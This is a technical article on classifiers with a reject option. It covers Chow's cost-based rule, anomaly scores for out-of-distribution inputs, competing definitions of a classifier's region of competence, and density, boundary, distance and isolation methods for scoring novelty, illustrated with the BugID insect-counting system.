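# Classification with a reject option: using anomaly scores to decline queries outside a classifier's region of competence

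## Why a classifier needs the option to decline

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as photographs into species, scanned marks into letters, or sensor readings into types of fault. A learning algorithm builds it from training data, which are inputs that people have already labelled. An ordinary classifier assigns one of its classes to every input, even when the input resembles nothing in the training data. Classification with a reject option also allows the system to decline to classify a query. The system can then pass the query to a person, request a new measurement, or leave the item unlabelled. Many systems decide when to decline by using a second model, called the competence model. This model computes an anomaly score, which is higher the less a query resembles the training data.

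The builders of BugID, a system for counting stream insects automatically, needed an option to decline and did not have a good enough one. *AI in Open Worlds* (Dietterich, 2024) describes how the system was meant to work. Field workers would collect specimens with a net, a laboratory would photograph them, and a classifier would identify each one to genus or species. The mix of species would then indicate which pollutants had been in the water. Entomologists supplied 100 specimens from each of 54 taxa (groups such as genera or species), and the classifier trained on them was right about 90% of the time.

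That figure holds only for specimens from the 54 taxa. The United States has about 1,200 species of freshwater insect and the world about 76,000, and a net also brings up small rocks, leaves and trash. The classifier assigns one of its 54 labels to every item, so it may count a pebble as a stonefly. In 2011 the team made a simple estimate of how well the system could tell novel classes from known ones, and got an equal error rate of 20%. At that threshold, the system rejects one in five specimens it should accept and accepts one in five items it should reject. Dietterich (2021), in *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence Part 3*, concludes that the classifier was unusable without a solution to the novel-class problem, and that the problem still needs solving.

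### The gate and its error rates

Write f for the classifier and x for a query. Most classifiers compute, for each known class k, an estimated probability p(k | x) that x belongs to k. These probabilities sum to 1, and f(x) is the class with the largest. The competence model computes the anomaly score A(x). One simple choice of A(x) is the distance from x to the nearest training example. The designer picks a threshold τ, and the gate works in two steps:

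1. Compute A(x), and decline if A(x) is greater than τ.
2. Otherwise return f(x).

*Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (Dietterich, 2021) draws this arrangement as a competence model placed in front of the classifier. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls this kind of gate a separated rejector because it takes no information from the classifier. Engineers can therefore add one to an existing classifier of any type, and they avoid running the classifier on declined queries. However, the gate has no information about which familiar inputs f gets wrong.

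An in-distribution input comes from the same distribution as the training data, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from any other. The false alarm rate is the share of in-distribution inputs that the gate declines, and the missed alarm rate is the share of OOD inputs that it accepts. The detection rate is one minus the missed alarm rate. Raising τ lowers the false alarm rate and raises the missed alarm rate, and the equal error rate is the value of both rates when they are equal. Some papers count OOD inputs as the "positives" and others count in-distribution inputs, so a "false positive rate" can refer to either error.

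Two more quantities describe the gate and the classifier together. Coverage is the share of queries that the classifier answers. Selective risk is the error rate on those answers. If a fraction α of all queries is OOD, then

coverage = (1 − α) × (1 − false alarm rate) + α × missed alarm rate.

BugID's figures show how a gate affects errors and coverage. Suppose a net brings up 1,000 items, half of which (an assumption for illustration) belong to none of the 54 taxa. Without a gate, the classifier mislabels all 500 foreign items and about 50 of the 500 familiar ones, so 55% of the count is wrong. With a gate at the equal error rate of 20%, it answers on 400 familiar items and 100 foreign ones, so coverage is 50%. If accuracy on the familiar items stays at 90%, it mislabels 40 of them and all 100 foreign items, for a selective risk of 28%. The gate roughly halves the error rate but also rejects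 100 specimens that belonged in the count.

All of these figures depend on the designer's choice of τ, but AUROC does not. AUROC is the probability that a randomly drawn OOD input has a higher anomaly score than a randomly drawn in-distribution input. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A high AUROC means that some threshold will separate the two groups well, but it does not identify that threshold.

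### Chow's rule

The oldest rule for declining a query uses only the class probabilities, not an anomaly score. C. K. Chow studied it in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970).

The rule follows from comparing two costs. Let a wrong answer cost W_e, a declined query W_r and a correct answer W_c, and let p be the probability of the top class. If the classifier answers, the expected cost is p × W_c + (1 − p) × W_e. If it declines, the cost is W_r. Declining is cheaper when W_r is the smaller of the two, and a little algebra turns that condition into

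decline when p < 1 − t, where t = (W_r − W_c) / (W_e − W_c).

If a correct answer has a loss of 0, an error a loss of 1 and a declined query a loss of 0.1, then t is 0.1 and the system should decline whenever the top class probability is below 0.9. For a photograph with a top probability of 0.85, answering has an expected loss of 0.15, which is more than the 0.1 for declining. At 0.95, the expected loss of answering falls to 0.05, so the classifier should answer.

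Under this rule, every query the classifier answers has a chance of error of at most t, so the overall error rate is also at most t. The top probability among n classes is always at least 1/n, so a system with t above 1 − 1/n never declines a query. With two classes, this makes the reject option useless when the penalty for declining is more than half the penalty for an error.

Chow gives an example of this trade-off with two equally common classes. Inputs from class 1 are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and inputs from class 2 are spread evenly between 0.5 and 2.5. The classes overlap between 0.5 and 1, where three eighths of all inputs fall. Class 1 is twice as dense there, so its probability is two thirds. If the classifier answers in the overlap, it errs on a third of those inputs, or one eighth of all inputs. If it declines there, it makes no errors anywhere, but it gives up correct answers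 on a quarter of all inputs. It therefore loses two correct answers for each error it avoids. On the cost scale above, declining is worthwhile only if it costs less than a third as much as an error.

The cost of declining can be hard to quantify, for instance when errors harm patients and declined queries take up a specialist's time. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) considers two formulations that don't require this cost. The designer can set a ceiling on selective risk and maximize coverage, or set a floor on coverage and minimize selective risk. The paper proves that both problems have solutions of the same form as Chow's rule for the cost-based problem. The classifier declines when the expected loss at x exceeds a threshold, with a random choice for ties where one is needed.

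Chow's theorem depends on having the true class probabilities. Before deriving it, Chow removes every region of the input space where the distribution of inputs has zero density. This is harmless for the theorem, which assumes that no input comes from those regions, but a pebble given to an insect classifier can fall in one of them. In Chow's own example, an input at 50 has zero density under both classes, so its class probabilities are zero divided by zero. The theorem doesn't cover such an input, but a trained classifier will still return a number for it.

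### Why class probabilities can miss novelty

The probability a classifier reports can be very misleading. For example, a logistic classifier with two classes and one input feature, x, might give class 1 a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−2x)) after training on inputs that fill the interval from −3 to 3. With a cut-off of 0.9, Chow's rule declines when x is between about −1.1 and 1.1, where the classes are hard to tell apart. It never declines outside that range, even far from the training inputs. The table compares the rule with a gate whose anomaly score is the distance to the nearest training input, with τ set to 1.

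| x | Top class probability | Chow's rule, cut-off 0.9 | A(x) | Gate, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.73 | decline | 0 | answer |
| 2 | 0.98 | answer | 0 | answer |
| 10 | 0.999999998 | answer | 7 | decline |

At x = 10 the classifier is more confident than at any point in its training data, though no training point lies within seven units. The learning algorithm fitted the slope to inputs near zero, but the formula applies it at any distance. The probabilities sum to 1 over the known classes, so they compare those classes with one another and assign no probability to "none of these". The formula also doesn't include how common inputs like x were in training. Dietterich distinguishes a classifier, which models the probability of the label given the input, from an anomaly detector, which needs the probability of the input itself, either overall or within each class.

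*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a large family of neural networks behaves in the same way as the crude classifier in the example. A ReLU network is one whose units output the larger of zero and their input. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and inside each region every class score is a linear function of the input, plus a constant. If almost any input is multiplied by a larger and larger number, it eventually stays inside a single region. There the class scores change at different constant rates, so the gap between the highest score and the others grows without limit. The softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, then drives the top probability towards 1. The proof requires only that no two classes have identical slopes within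 a region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. They add that neither a reject option based on the classifier's output nor rescaling the softmax will catch these inputs.

The theorem does not apply directly to images, as Hein and colleagues note, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so no image can be arbitrarily far from the training images. It also depends on the type of network. In a radial basis function network, the class scores are sums of bumps centred on the training examples, and they fall to zero with distance. Hein and colleagues show that such a network gives nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from its data, so Chow's rule would decline there with any reasonable cut-off.

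Class probabilities carry some information about novelty in photographs. Dietterich reports an experiment by Garrepalli on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small images in 100 classes, with 80 classes known to the network and 20 held back. Using the highest class probability to pick out images from the held-back classes gave an AUROC of 0.67, which is better than chance but far below what a system for counting stream insects would need.

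### Ambiguity and novelty

Dietterich lists four situations in which an otherwise competent classifier may fail. The query may lie near a decision boundary because its features are ambiguous, as when a photograph of a stonefly hides the mark that distinguishes it from a similar one. It may lie in a region where the training labels are noisy, for example because entomologists often disagree about the genus. It may lie where training data are sparse, as with a rarely collected larval stage of a known species. Or it may belong to a novel class, one absent from the training data.

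Ambiguity rejection means declining a query because the known classes cannot be told apart at that input, as happens near decision boundaries or where labels are noisy. Chow's rule is its standard form. Novelty rejection means declining a query because an anomaly score shows that it is unlike the training data, as happens in sparse regions or with novel classes. In the table above, the input at 0.5 calls for ambiguity rejection and the input at 10 for novelty rejection, and each method accepts the input that the other should reject. A net full of insects and gravel contains both kinds of query, which is why some systems use rules that combine the two criteria.

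The distinction also affects what a designer should do about declined queries. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that where two classes overlap, more training data of the same kind will not help, because the features do not determine the label. A sharper photograph might help. Where training data is sparse, the natural remedy is to collect more specimens. For a novel class, the designer needs to add a new label as well as specimens, and then retrain the classifier.

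Surveys disagree about how to treat a classifier of the wrong type for the task, such as a straight line fitted to a curved boundary. Hendrickx and colleagues count the resulting mistakes as grounds for ambiguity rejection. Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, reserve ambiguity rejection for aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness that no amount of knowledge would remove. They treat the choice of model type as a separate problem, to be solved by switching between models. The second classification seems safer for a designer, because a classifier of the wrong type can give a probability of 0.99 to the wrong label in the middle of its training data, where neither Chow's rule nor an anomaly score will make the system decline. Whether such a point belongs to the classifier's region of competence depends on which of several rival definitions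 is used.

The terms for unfamiliar inputs overlap, and papers do not always distinguish between them. Dietterich defines an anomaly as a data point from a different process than the one that generates the normal, or "nominal", data. Under this definition, whether a point is an anomaly depends on its origin rather than its appearance. A misshapen specimen of a known species is therefore not an anomaly, however high its anomaly score, and declining it is a false alarm. "OOD input" means much the same as "anomaly" and is the usual term in work on neural networks. One main type of OOD input comes from a novel class, which papers also call an "alien", "open-set" or "open category" class. The other main type results from a change of camera or lighting that makes images of known classes look different.

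Some varieties of unfamiliar input are harder to detect than others. Dietterich contrasts two tests for a classifier of handwritten digits. In one, the unfamiliar inputs are pictures of clothing from another collection. In the other, the designer trains the classifier on the digits 1 to 5 and then tests it on all ten. He considers the clothing test usually easier, because collections of images differ in their overall statistics, and less realistic, because a postal scanner is unlikely to encounter pictures of clothing. BugID's foreign insects are like the missing digits, because they look much like the insects the classifier was trained to recognise and the same laboratory photographs them in the same way.

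### Early work

Both kinds of rejection are older than deep learning. Chow first derived his rule in 1957 for machines that read printed characters, and by 1970 he had reported that curves of errors against rejects had helped in the design of an optical page reader. Rejected characters were scanned again or inspected manually. Novelty rejection came later. The earliest work that Hendrickx and colleagues cite dates from 1985, and they take the name "distance rejection" from Dubuisson and Masson (1993). *Detecting Novel Classes with Applications to Fault Diagnosis* (Smyth and Mellstrom, 1992) describes a classifier that rejects classes absent from its training by estimating how densely the training data fill each part of the input space. On a NASA fault-diagnosis task, it identified data from novel classes that conventional classifiers missed.

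At about the same time, Pomerleau applied the idea to a self-driving van at Carnegie Mellon University in *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation*. His neural network took a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels and produced a steering direction and a copy of the image. The network had few internal units, so it could copy well only roads like those it had trained on. A poor copy therefore signaled an unfamiliar road. Along a quarter-mile stretch that began as a single-lane path and became a two-lane street, the correlation between copying error and steering error was 0.92.

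The van drove more slowly when the copying error was high. Its software also ran several networks side by side, each trained for a different kind of road, and steered with the one that copied the current image best. The van drove this way on one-, two- and four-lane roads at up to 30 miles per hour. A high copying error in all the networks would indicate that none of them was suited to the road, and the system should then decline. Pomerleau attributed the method's success to the small number of internal units and the narrow range of the training, and he left its use outside driving for later work.

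## What a classifier's region of competence is

Pomerleau's software measured how unfamiliar a road was, but he was concerned with whether the van would steer badly. Although the two quantities rose and fell together on his test stretch, they are different, and writers on the reject option disagree about which one defines a region of competence. Some mean the inputs that resemble the training data, and others mean the inputs on which the classifier is seldom wrong. Engineers who must approve a system often mean the inputs on which somebody has checked it.

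### Three definitions

Under the density definition, the region of competence is every input x with p(x) ≥ λ, where p(x) is the density of training inputs around x and λ is a cut-off that the designer picks. An anomaly score stands in for this density and is low where p(x) is high. *Open Set Intrusion Recognition for Fine-Grained Attack Categorization* (2017) applies the definition to network traffic. The system uses the classifier's label when the training data give a sample strong statistical support. Otherwise, it marks the sample "unknown" and keeps it for analysis and perhaps for retraining.

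Under the error definition, the region is every input x with r(x) ≤ ε, where r(x) is the probability that f(x) is wrong given x, and ε is the error rate the user can tolerate. Chow's rule gives exactly this region if it has the true class probabilities and every query belongs to a known class. This definition is closest to what a user wants, but nobody can observe r(x). Dietterich (2021), in *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*, points out that measuring a class probability at a single point would take many examples identical to that point. In practice an analyst pools nearby examples, so the estimate describes the neighbourhood rather than the point itself.

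Under the tested definition, the region covers the kinds of input for which someone has measured the error rate on labelled data and found it low enough. Kinds might be defined by taxon, hospital or camera. A small test sample leaves the true error rate uncertain. If a classifier correctly labels all 30 test specimens of a taxon, its true error rate on that taxon could still be almost 10%, at 95% confidence. With 100 correct out of 100, the upper bound is about 3%.

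A good test result is an average over a group of inputs, so a group can pass its test and still contain inputs that the classifier nearly always gets wrong. In *(Some) Steps Toward Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Dietterich (2021) warns that when intervals predict an AI system's behavior with an 80% guarantee, the guarantee holds over all queries from the same distribution as the training data but may fail badly for a particular query. He cites a theorem by Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani that a guarantee for each individual point is impossible without assumptions about the distribution.

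### Where the definitions disagree

In the one-feature example from the previous section, the density of training data near an input does not determine the classifier's error rate there. At x = 0.5, training data are plentiful, but the classifier errs on about 27% of inputs. At x = 10, far outside the training data, the classifier is always right if class 1 extends that far, and the gate then rejects a correct answer. If inputs there belong to a novel class, the classifier is always wrong. The training data fit both possibilities equally well.

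Four harder cases show the disagreement in practice.

| Query | Dense training data? | Low expected error? | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare specimen with an unmistakable mark | No | Yes | Seldom, for lack of examples |
| Known species under a new camera, still labelled correctly | Often no | Yes | Only once someone tests that camera |
| Novel species that looks like a known one | Yes | No | Apparently, but only on the known species |
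| Ordinary photograph given to a large pretrained model | Probably, but hard to check | Depends on the task | Only for tasks someone has tried |

A density cut-off that declines the rarest 5% of familiar inputs will decline them even if the classifier handles them well. In *Anomaly Detection in Machine Learning and Computer Vision*, Dietterich describes a similar case, the novel sub-category, with the example of a Chihuahua shown to a classifier trained only on beagles and golden retrievers. If the label is "dog", the classifier may well be right, even though the animal is unlike any in its training data.

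The new camera is an example of what Dietterich calls nuisance novelty, meaning unfamiliarity that has no bearing on the task, such as a changed background. Other changes in how people collect images can matter. Dietterich's example of an OOD input is a side-view chest X-ray given to a classifier trained only on front views. The disease is the same, but the marks the classifier uses may be missing or in the wrong place. Distance from the training data measures how large a change is, but does not directly measure whether it matters for the task.

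The lookalike species creates a different difficulty. Let β(x) be the share of novel-class items among all queries that look like x, and let r₀(x) be the classifier's error rate on the known-class items among them. Every novel item gets a wrong label, so

r(x) = β(x) + (1 − β(x)) × r₀(x).

Suppose r₀ is 0.05 and the tolerance ε is 0.1. If lookalikes make up 2% of such items in a stream, r is about 0.07 and the photograph lies inside the region. If they make up half, r is about 0.53 and the same photograph lies outside it. Under the error definition, a region of competence therefore depends on both the classifier and where people use it. An anomaly score computed from x alone is the same in both streams, and a test on the original species can't detect the difference either.

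The density definition is hardest to apply to large pretrained models. Their training collections are enormous and often unpublished, so a designer can't estimate p(x), and few everyday objects are unlike everything in them. Dietterich describes three nested sets. The space of all possibilities contains the part that designers know about, which contains the part that a system's features can represent. A narrow classifier represents only the distinctions its task requires, but in a large pretrained model the representable part nearly fills the known part. He expects such a model to have suitable features for a Onewheel, a one-wheeled electric board, even if its training data included none.

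Good features do not guarantee competence, and Dietterich adds that what these models learn may be unreliable. A model trained on thousands of stonefly photographs may still confuse two genera. The practical remedy is to define the region of competence by the task instead of the pretraining data, for example by fitting the anomaly score to labelled examples of the 54 taxa. Engineers of safety-critical systems similarly specify an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which they intend a system to work, and then have to test the system under those conditions.

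### Whether familiarity tracks accuracy

A designer who can compute only familiarity needs to know how well it predicts error. Müller, Radev and colleagues (2023) tested this on a large scale in *Finding Competence Regions in Domain Generalization*. In domain generalization, a classifier trains on several domains, such as photographs, paintings and sketches, and must then recognise the same classes in another domain, such as cartoons. The gate should accept the cartoons that the classifier can classify correctly. It can't simply decline all OOD inputs, because nearly every cartoon is OOD.

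One definition of a classifier's competence region is the set of inputs whose "incompetence score" is at or below a threshold. The score is an anomaly score computed from the classifier's features or outputs. For the score to be useful, accuracy on the accepted inputs must fall steadily as the threshold rises, for any mild shift in the inputs. The definition therefore uses familiarity to set the region and accuracy to evaluate it. In one example with cartoon images, the classifier correctly labelled all nine of the images with the lowest scores but only two of the nine with the highest.

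The full experiment combined nine scores, nine classifiers and 32 tasks from six collections of images, for a total of 2,592 runs. Müller and colleagues set each threshold to accept 95% of in-distribution validation images, a false alarm rate of 5%. The table gives median results for two of the scores. Deep-KNN measures the distance to nearby training examples in feature space, and Logit uses the classifier's largest raw class score. "Gain" is the accuracy on accepted images minus the accuracy on all images from the new domain. "Gap" is the accuracy on accepted images minus the classifier's in-distribution accuracy. Both are in percentage points.

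| Collection | Deep-KNN gain | Deep-KNN gap | Deep-KNN coverage | Logit gain | Logit gap | Logit coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 11 | 0 | 66% | 9 | −3 | 80% |
| OfficeHome | 8 | −13 | 82% | 9 | −13 | 81% |
| VLCS | 2 | −9 | 87% | 2 | −10 | 92% |
| TerraIncognita | 32 | −8 | 37% | 5 | −34 | 85% |
| DomainNet | 4 | −6 | 85% | 2 | −8 | 93% |
| SVIRO | 4 | 0 | 28% | 2 | 0 | 67% |

The classifier was more accurate on accepted images in every row, so familiarity is related to accuracy, but the strength of the relationship varies widely. TerraIncognita contains photographs of wild animals from automatic cameras, and each task tests the classifier at a camera location absent from its training. Taking the medians at face value, accuracy was about 50 points lower on the images that Deep-KNN declined than on those it accepted. SVIRO contains images of car interiors, with a new model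 of car as the new domain. The same calculation gives a difference of only about six points there, although Deep-KNN declined 72% of the images as unfamiliar.

The benefit of declining also depends on the choice of score. Three scores that model the overall shape of the training data in feature space gained two points of accuracy or less on four of the six collections, and on DomainNet they lowered accuracy by a median of one point. Different scores evidently measure different kinds of unfamiliarity, some of which have little to do with error.

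In most collections, accuracy on the accepted images was also lower than in-distribution accuracy. Müller and colleagues tried to close this gap by learning from in-distribution data how the probability of error depends on the score, then using that probability to set the threshold. With ViM, a score that combines features and class scores, this recovered the original accuracy in most cases, but the classifier accepted few images. With Logit, it often failed. The relation between score and error can change in a new domain, and the designer has no labels from that domain to detect the change.

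They also added images of unknown classes to 16 of the test domains, where these images made up as much as a quarter of the total. The gain from declining queries increased most with ViM, which uses the classifier's features, and less with scores based only on the classifier's outputs. The two kinds of score had usually performed about equally in tests without unknown classes. A designer who expects novel classes therefore has a stronger reason to use a score that draws on the features.

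Six of the nine classifiers in the study by Müller and colleagues were trained with methods designed to make a network robust to new domains. The researchers were surprised that none of the six was consistently and significantly more accurate inside the competence region than a network with ordinary training. The robust methods had no clear advantage on the complete test domains either, so there was little extra competence for a gate to detect. The result doesn't show that robust training harms the region, or that no such method could enlarge it.

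### Judging an input by whether the classifier can handle it

The usual evaluation scores a detector on how well it tells one collection from another, as in the test with digits and clothing. This can penalise a gate for accepting images that the classifier gets right, such as some of the cartoons, which seems odd if the gate should keep them. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) criticise the usual test for two reasons. It rewards a detector for accepting a familiar image that the classifier mislabels. It also leaves out images of known classes altered by noise, blur or a change of style, only some of which the classifier can handle.

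Test images can also be sorted by whether the classifier labels them correctly, regardless of which collection they came from. A detector should then accept an image if the classifier's label matches the human one and decline it otherwise. This applies the error definition to single answers, so a correctly labelled sketch belongs inside the region and a mislabelled photograph from the original collection belongs outside.

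The ranking of two anomaly scores can reverse when only correctly labelled images count as in-distribution. For one standard network, Zhu and colleagues compared the highest class probability, the simplest score, with GradNorm, a newer score based on the network's gradients, using the missed alarm rate at a false alarm rate of 5%. The simple score was 27.54% worse when every image from the original collection counted as in-distribution, but 16.55% better when only the correctly labelled ones did. Across 45 classifiers and eight test sets, the simple score matched or beat recent scores, and some detectors that did best with one classifier almost failed with another.

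In practice, this proposal can be used to test a reject option but not to decide which queries to decline, since nobody has the human label when a query arrives. It also counts lucky guesses as competence. A classifier that guesses between two indistinguishable species will be right about half the time, so the proposal puts about half of those specimens inside the region and half outside, even though no feature could separate them. Using expected error avoids this problem, but expected error can't be observed. The proposal also groups mislabelled familiar images with novel ones, which favours scores that respond to ambiguity and is probably part of the reason the highest class probability does so well. That grouping is reasonable for deciding which answers to trust, but the older test is better suited to finding new species in a net.

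### The applicability domain in chemistry

Chemists have worked with regions of competence for decades, under the name "applicability domain". They use statistical models to predict a property of a compound, such as its toxicity to fish, from numerical descriptions of its structure. A model's applicability domain is the range of compounds for which its predictions are reliable. In 2004 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that coordinates chemical testing rules, adopted five principles for validating these models for regulatory use, and the third requires "a defined domain of applicability". Under European chemicals law, a company may submit a prediction in place of a laboratory test only if the compound falls inside the model's domain and other conditions are met.

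One common check uses leverage, a quantity from linear regression. Let X be the table of training compounds, with n rows and one column for each of the model's k coefficients, and let x be the corresponding row for a new compound, written as a column. Its leverage is

h(x) = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x.

A compound's leverage increases with its distance from the centre of the training set, relative to how widely the training compounds spread in that direction. The average leverage of the training compounds is k/n, where k is the number of model coefficients and n is the number of training compounds. A common warning limit is three times this average, which is 0.1 for a model with 4 coefficients and 120 training compounds.

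This gate is the same kind as A(x) > τ and has the same weakness. A compound can have low leverage even though the training set contains nothing like it, because it can sit near the centre of the set in a gap between two chemical families. The practice is instructive mainly because it divides responsibility between the developer, who has to state the domain along with the model, and the person using a prediction, who has to check the compound against that domain.

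### Dietterich's argument for a competence model

Dietterich would extend a similar duty to classifiers in general. His lecture states the goal as follows: "Every classifier should also have a model of its own competence". A competence model in this sense need not be an anomaly detector. He proposes calibrated probabilities, which match the true frequencies of the classes, for ambiguous queries, and an anomaly detector for unfamiliar ones. The case for the detector, put together from his talks, rests on four premises:

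1. OOD queries will arrive.
2. The classifier errs more on them than on familiar queries.
3. A detector can recognise them.
4. Declining such a query costs less than answering it wrongly.

A system that works outdoors will almost certainly receive OOD queries. Dietterich's examples include a self-driving car from Europe that meets a kangaroo in Australia, and a car trained in clear weather that has to drive in rain. Even a fixed benchmark can contain OOD queries. *Open Set Intrusion Recognition for Fine-Grained Attack Categorization* notes that in KDDCUP'99, a well-known collection of network attacks, some types of attack appear only at test time.

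Whether a classifier errs more on OOD queries depends on the kind of query. If a query comes from a novel class, any known class the classifier assigns is wrong by definition, and more data on the known classes need not help. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich*, reports that his team gave novel-class queries to random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. As the training set grew, the forests became very confident that these queries belonged to known classes. The team saw a similar effect when it gave images from the computer game NetHack to a network trained on small photographs.

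For known classes in new conditions, the premise holds on average, but the size of the effect varies widely. The medians from Müller and colleagues imply that accuracy fell by about 40 points at new camera locations in TerraIncognita and by about four in new cars in SVIRO. Dietterich's lecture avoids this difficulty by setting distribution shift aside and assuming that the only unfamiliar inputs at run time belong to novel classes. His argument is therefore strongest for BugID and weaker for a system whose main risk is a new camera.

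Dietterich (2025) credits large pretrained vision models with major improvements in detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, but says that no method is guaranteed to detect all novelty. The downside of declining a query depends on who or what receives it instead.

The premises can all be true and still not justify a gate, because the amounts matter. Set the cost of an error at 1 and the cost of declining at c. Let α be the share of queries that are OOD, d the detection rate and φ the false alarm rate. Let e_o be the classifier's error rate on the OOD inputs that the gate declines, and e_i its error rate on the familiar ones that it declines. The average saving per query is

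α × d × (e_o − c) − (1 − α) × φ × (c − e_i).

BugID detects 80% of foreign items and falsely flags 20% of familiar ones. With an error rate of 1 on novel classes (e_o), an error rate of 0.1 on familiar ones (e_i) and an assumed loss of 0.3 for declining (c), the gate reduces the average loss by 0.26 per item if half the items are foreign. If one in a hundred is foreign, the gate increases the average loss by about 0.03. The break-even point is about one in fifteen. If the foreign items instead come from a new camera that raises the error rate only to 0.2, e_o is below c, and even a perfect detector would make matters worse by declining. "Every classifier" is thus too strong if it means that every classifier should decline whatever looks unfamiliar. It is easier to defend as a demand that designers find out how often foreign items arrive, and what the classifier does with them, before deciding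 whether to decline them.

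## How anomaly scores are computed

The five classic families of methods for computing an anomaly score from training data are density, boundary, distance, isolation and reconstruction. They all rely on what *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) calls the concentration assumption, that most normal data occupies a small part of the space of possible inputs. Anomalies can lie anywhere else and need not resemble one another, so designers usually model the normal data and score inputs by how much they differ from it.

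Ruff and colleagues note that essentially the same methods detect true anomalies, rare members of a known class, and changes in what counts as normal.

### Density

A density method estimates p(x), the probability density of training inputs around x, and uses

A(x) = −log p(x).

Information theorists call this quantity surprisal. The simplest estimate fits a Gaussian, or bell curve, with a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ. The matrix records how widely each feature varies and how the features vary together. With d features, the surprisal is

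−log p(x) = ½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) + ½ log det Σ + (d/2) log 2π.

Only the first term depends on x. Without the ½, it is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far x is from the mean after allowing for the spread and correlation of the features.

Dietterich gives an example with 100 points drawn from a two-dimensional Gaussian. The fitted mean is (1.97, 1.89), the standard deviations are 1.04 and 2.00, and the correlation between the two features is 0.70. The score for the point (3, −2) takes four steps:

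1. Subtract the mean, which leaves (1.03, −3.89).
2. Divide by the standard deviations, which gives a = 0.99 and b = −1.95. Neither value is remarkable by itself.
3. Allow for the correlation ρ. With two features, the squared Mahalanobis distance is (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²), which is 14.8 here. The distance is therefore about 3.8.
4. Halve 14.8 and add the constant terms, which come to 2.2. The surprisal is 9.6.

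At the mean, the surprisal is just the constant 2.2, so the density at (3, −2) is about 1,600 times lower than at the mean.

The correlation causes this, because points with a high first coordinate usually have a high second coordinate too. Among points that are 0.99 standard deviations above the mean on the first axis, the second coordinate averages 0.70 standard deviations above its own mean, with a spread of only 0.71. The second coordinate of (3, −2) is 1.95 standard deviations below its mean, which puts it about 3.7 times that spread from the average. With no correlation, the point's distance would be 2.2 and its surprisal 5.0. The point (3, 5.8) is as far from the mean on each axis as (3, −2), but both its coordinates are above their means, so its distance is only 2.0. A gate that compared each feature separately with its usual range would accept both points.

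Few real data sets have the shape of a single Gaussian. Kernel density estimation instead places a small bump k on each of the N training points and averages them:

p(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ k(‖x − xᵢ‖, σ²).

The scores depend heavily on the width σ of the bumps and only slightly on their shape. If the bumps are too narrow, ordinary gaps between training points look anomalous, and if they are too wide, they cover real gaps. The method's main weakness is that the data needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of features.

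Two other methods try to avoid this problem. LODA, a lightweight detector, projects the data onto many random directions, builds a one-dimensional histogram along each, and averages a point's surprisal across the histograms. A deep density model learns an invertible function F that turns a Gaussian into the distribution of the data. To score x, the model computes the Gaussian density at F⁻¹(x) and multiplies it by |det ∂F⁻¹/∂x|, which corrects for how F stretches space. However, because of this stretching, the density at a point can be a poor guide to how common its neighbourhood is.

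### Boundaries

A gate needs only the line between accepting and declining, so estimating the density everywhere may be unnecessary work. The one-class support vector machine (SVM) looks for that line directly. The designer chooses a kernel k, a function that measures how similar two inputs are, and a share ν of the training data to leave outside. The kernel implicitly maps the inputs into another space. There the algorithm finds the flat surface that lies as far as possible from the origin while keeping a share 1 − ν of the training points on its far side. The score is

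A(x) = ρ − Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ).

The algorithm learns the offset ρ and the weights αᵢ. Only some training points, called support vectors, have nonzero weights. A query that resembles many support vectors has a low score, and a query with a score above zero lies outside the boundary. A related method, support vector data description, encloses the same share of the data in the smallest possible sphere.

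The result depends on the designer's choice of kernel and kernel width, and irrelevant features distort the similarities. With a Gaussian kernel, the similarities fall toward zero for queries well outside the boundary, so these queries all get nearly the same score, ρ, however far away they are.

### Distances and isolation

The nearest-neighbour score is less sensitive to a single odd training example if it averages the distances from x to its k closest training points instead of using only the closest. It ranks queries without estimating a density, but it treats a given distance the same everywhere in the space, even though a distance of two units may be normal where training examples vary widely and extraordinary where they are nearly identical.

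The local outlier factor corrects for this. In simplified form,

A(x) = (distance from x to its k-th nearest neighbour) / (average distance from those neighbours to their own k-th nearest neighbours).

If a query is 2 units from its k-th neighbour and its neighbours have a typical distance of 0.5, the score is 4. If their typical distance is also 2, the score is 1.

The quality of both scores depends on the distance measure they use. A feature that appears twice in the data counts twice, and irrelevant features add noise. Distances also become less informative as the number of features grows. If points fill a disc evenly, 19% of them lie in the outer tenth of its radius, compared with 99.997% in a 100-dimensional ball. Dietterich notes that the distances between pairs of points are nearly the same in such high-dimensional spaces, and recommends reducing the number of dimensions as far as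 possible.

An isolation forest replaces distance with the number of random cuts needed to separate a point from the rest. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Choose a feature at random, then a cutting point at random between its lowest and highest values.
2. Split the data there, and repeat within each part until every training point is alone.
3. Build about 100 such trees and find the average depth d(x) at which x ends up.
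4. Compute A(x) = 2^(−d(x)/r), where r is the depth expected for the data set.

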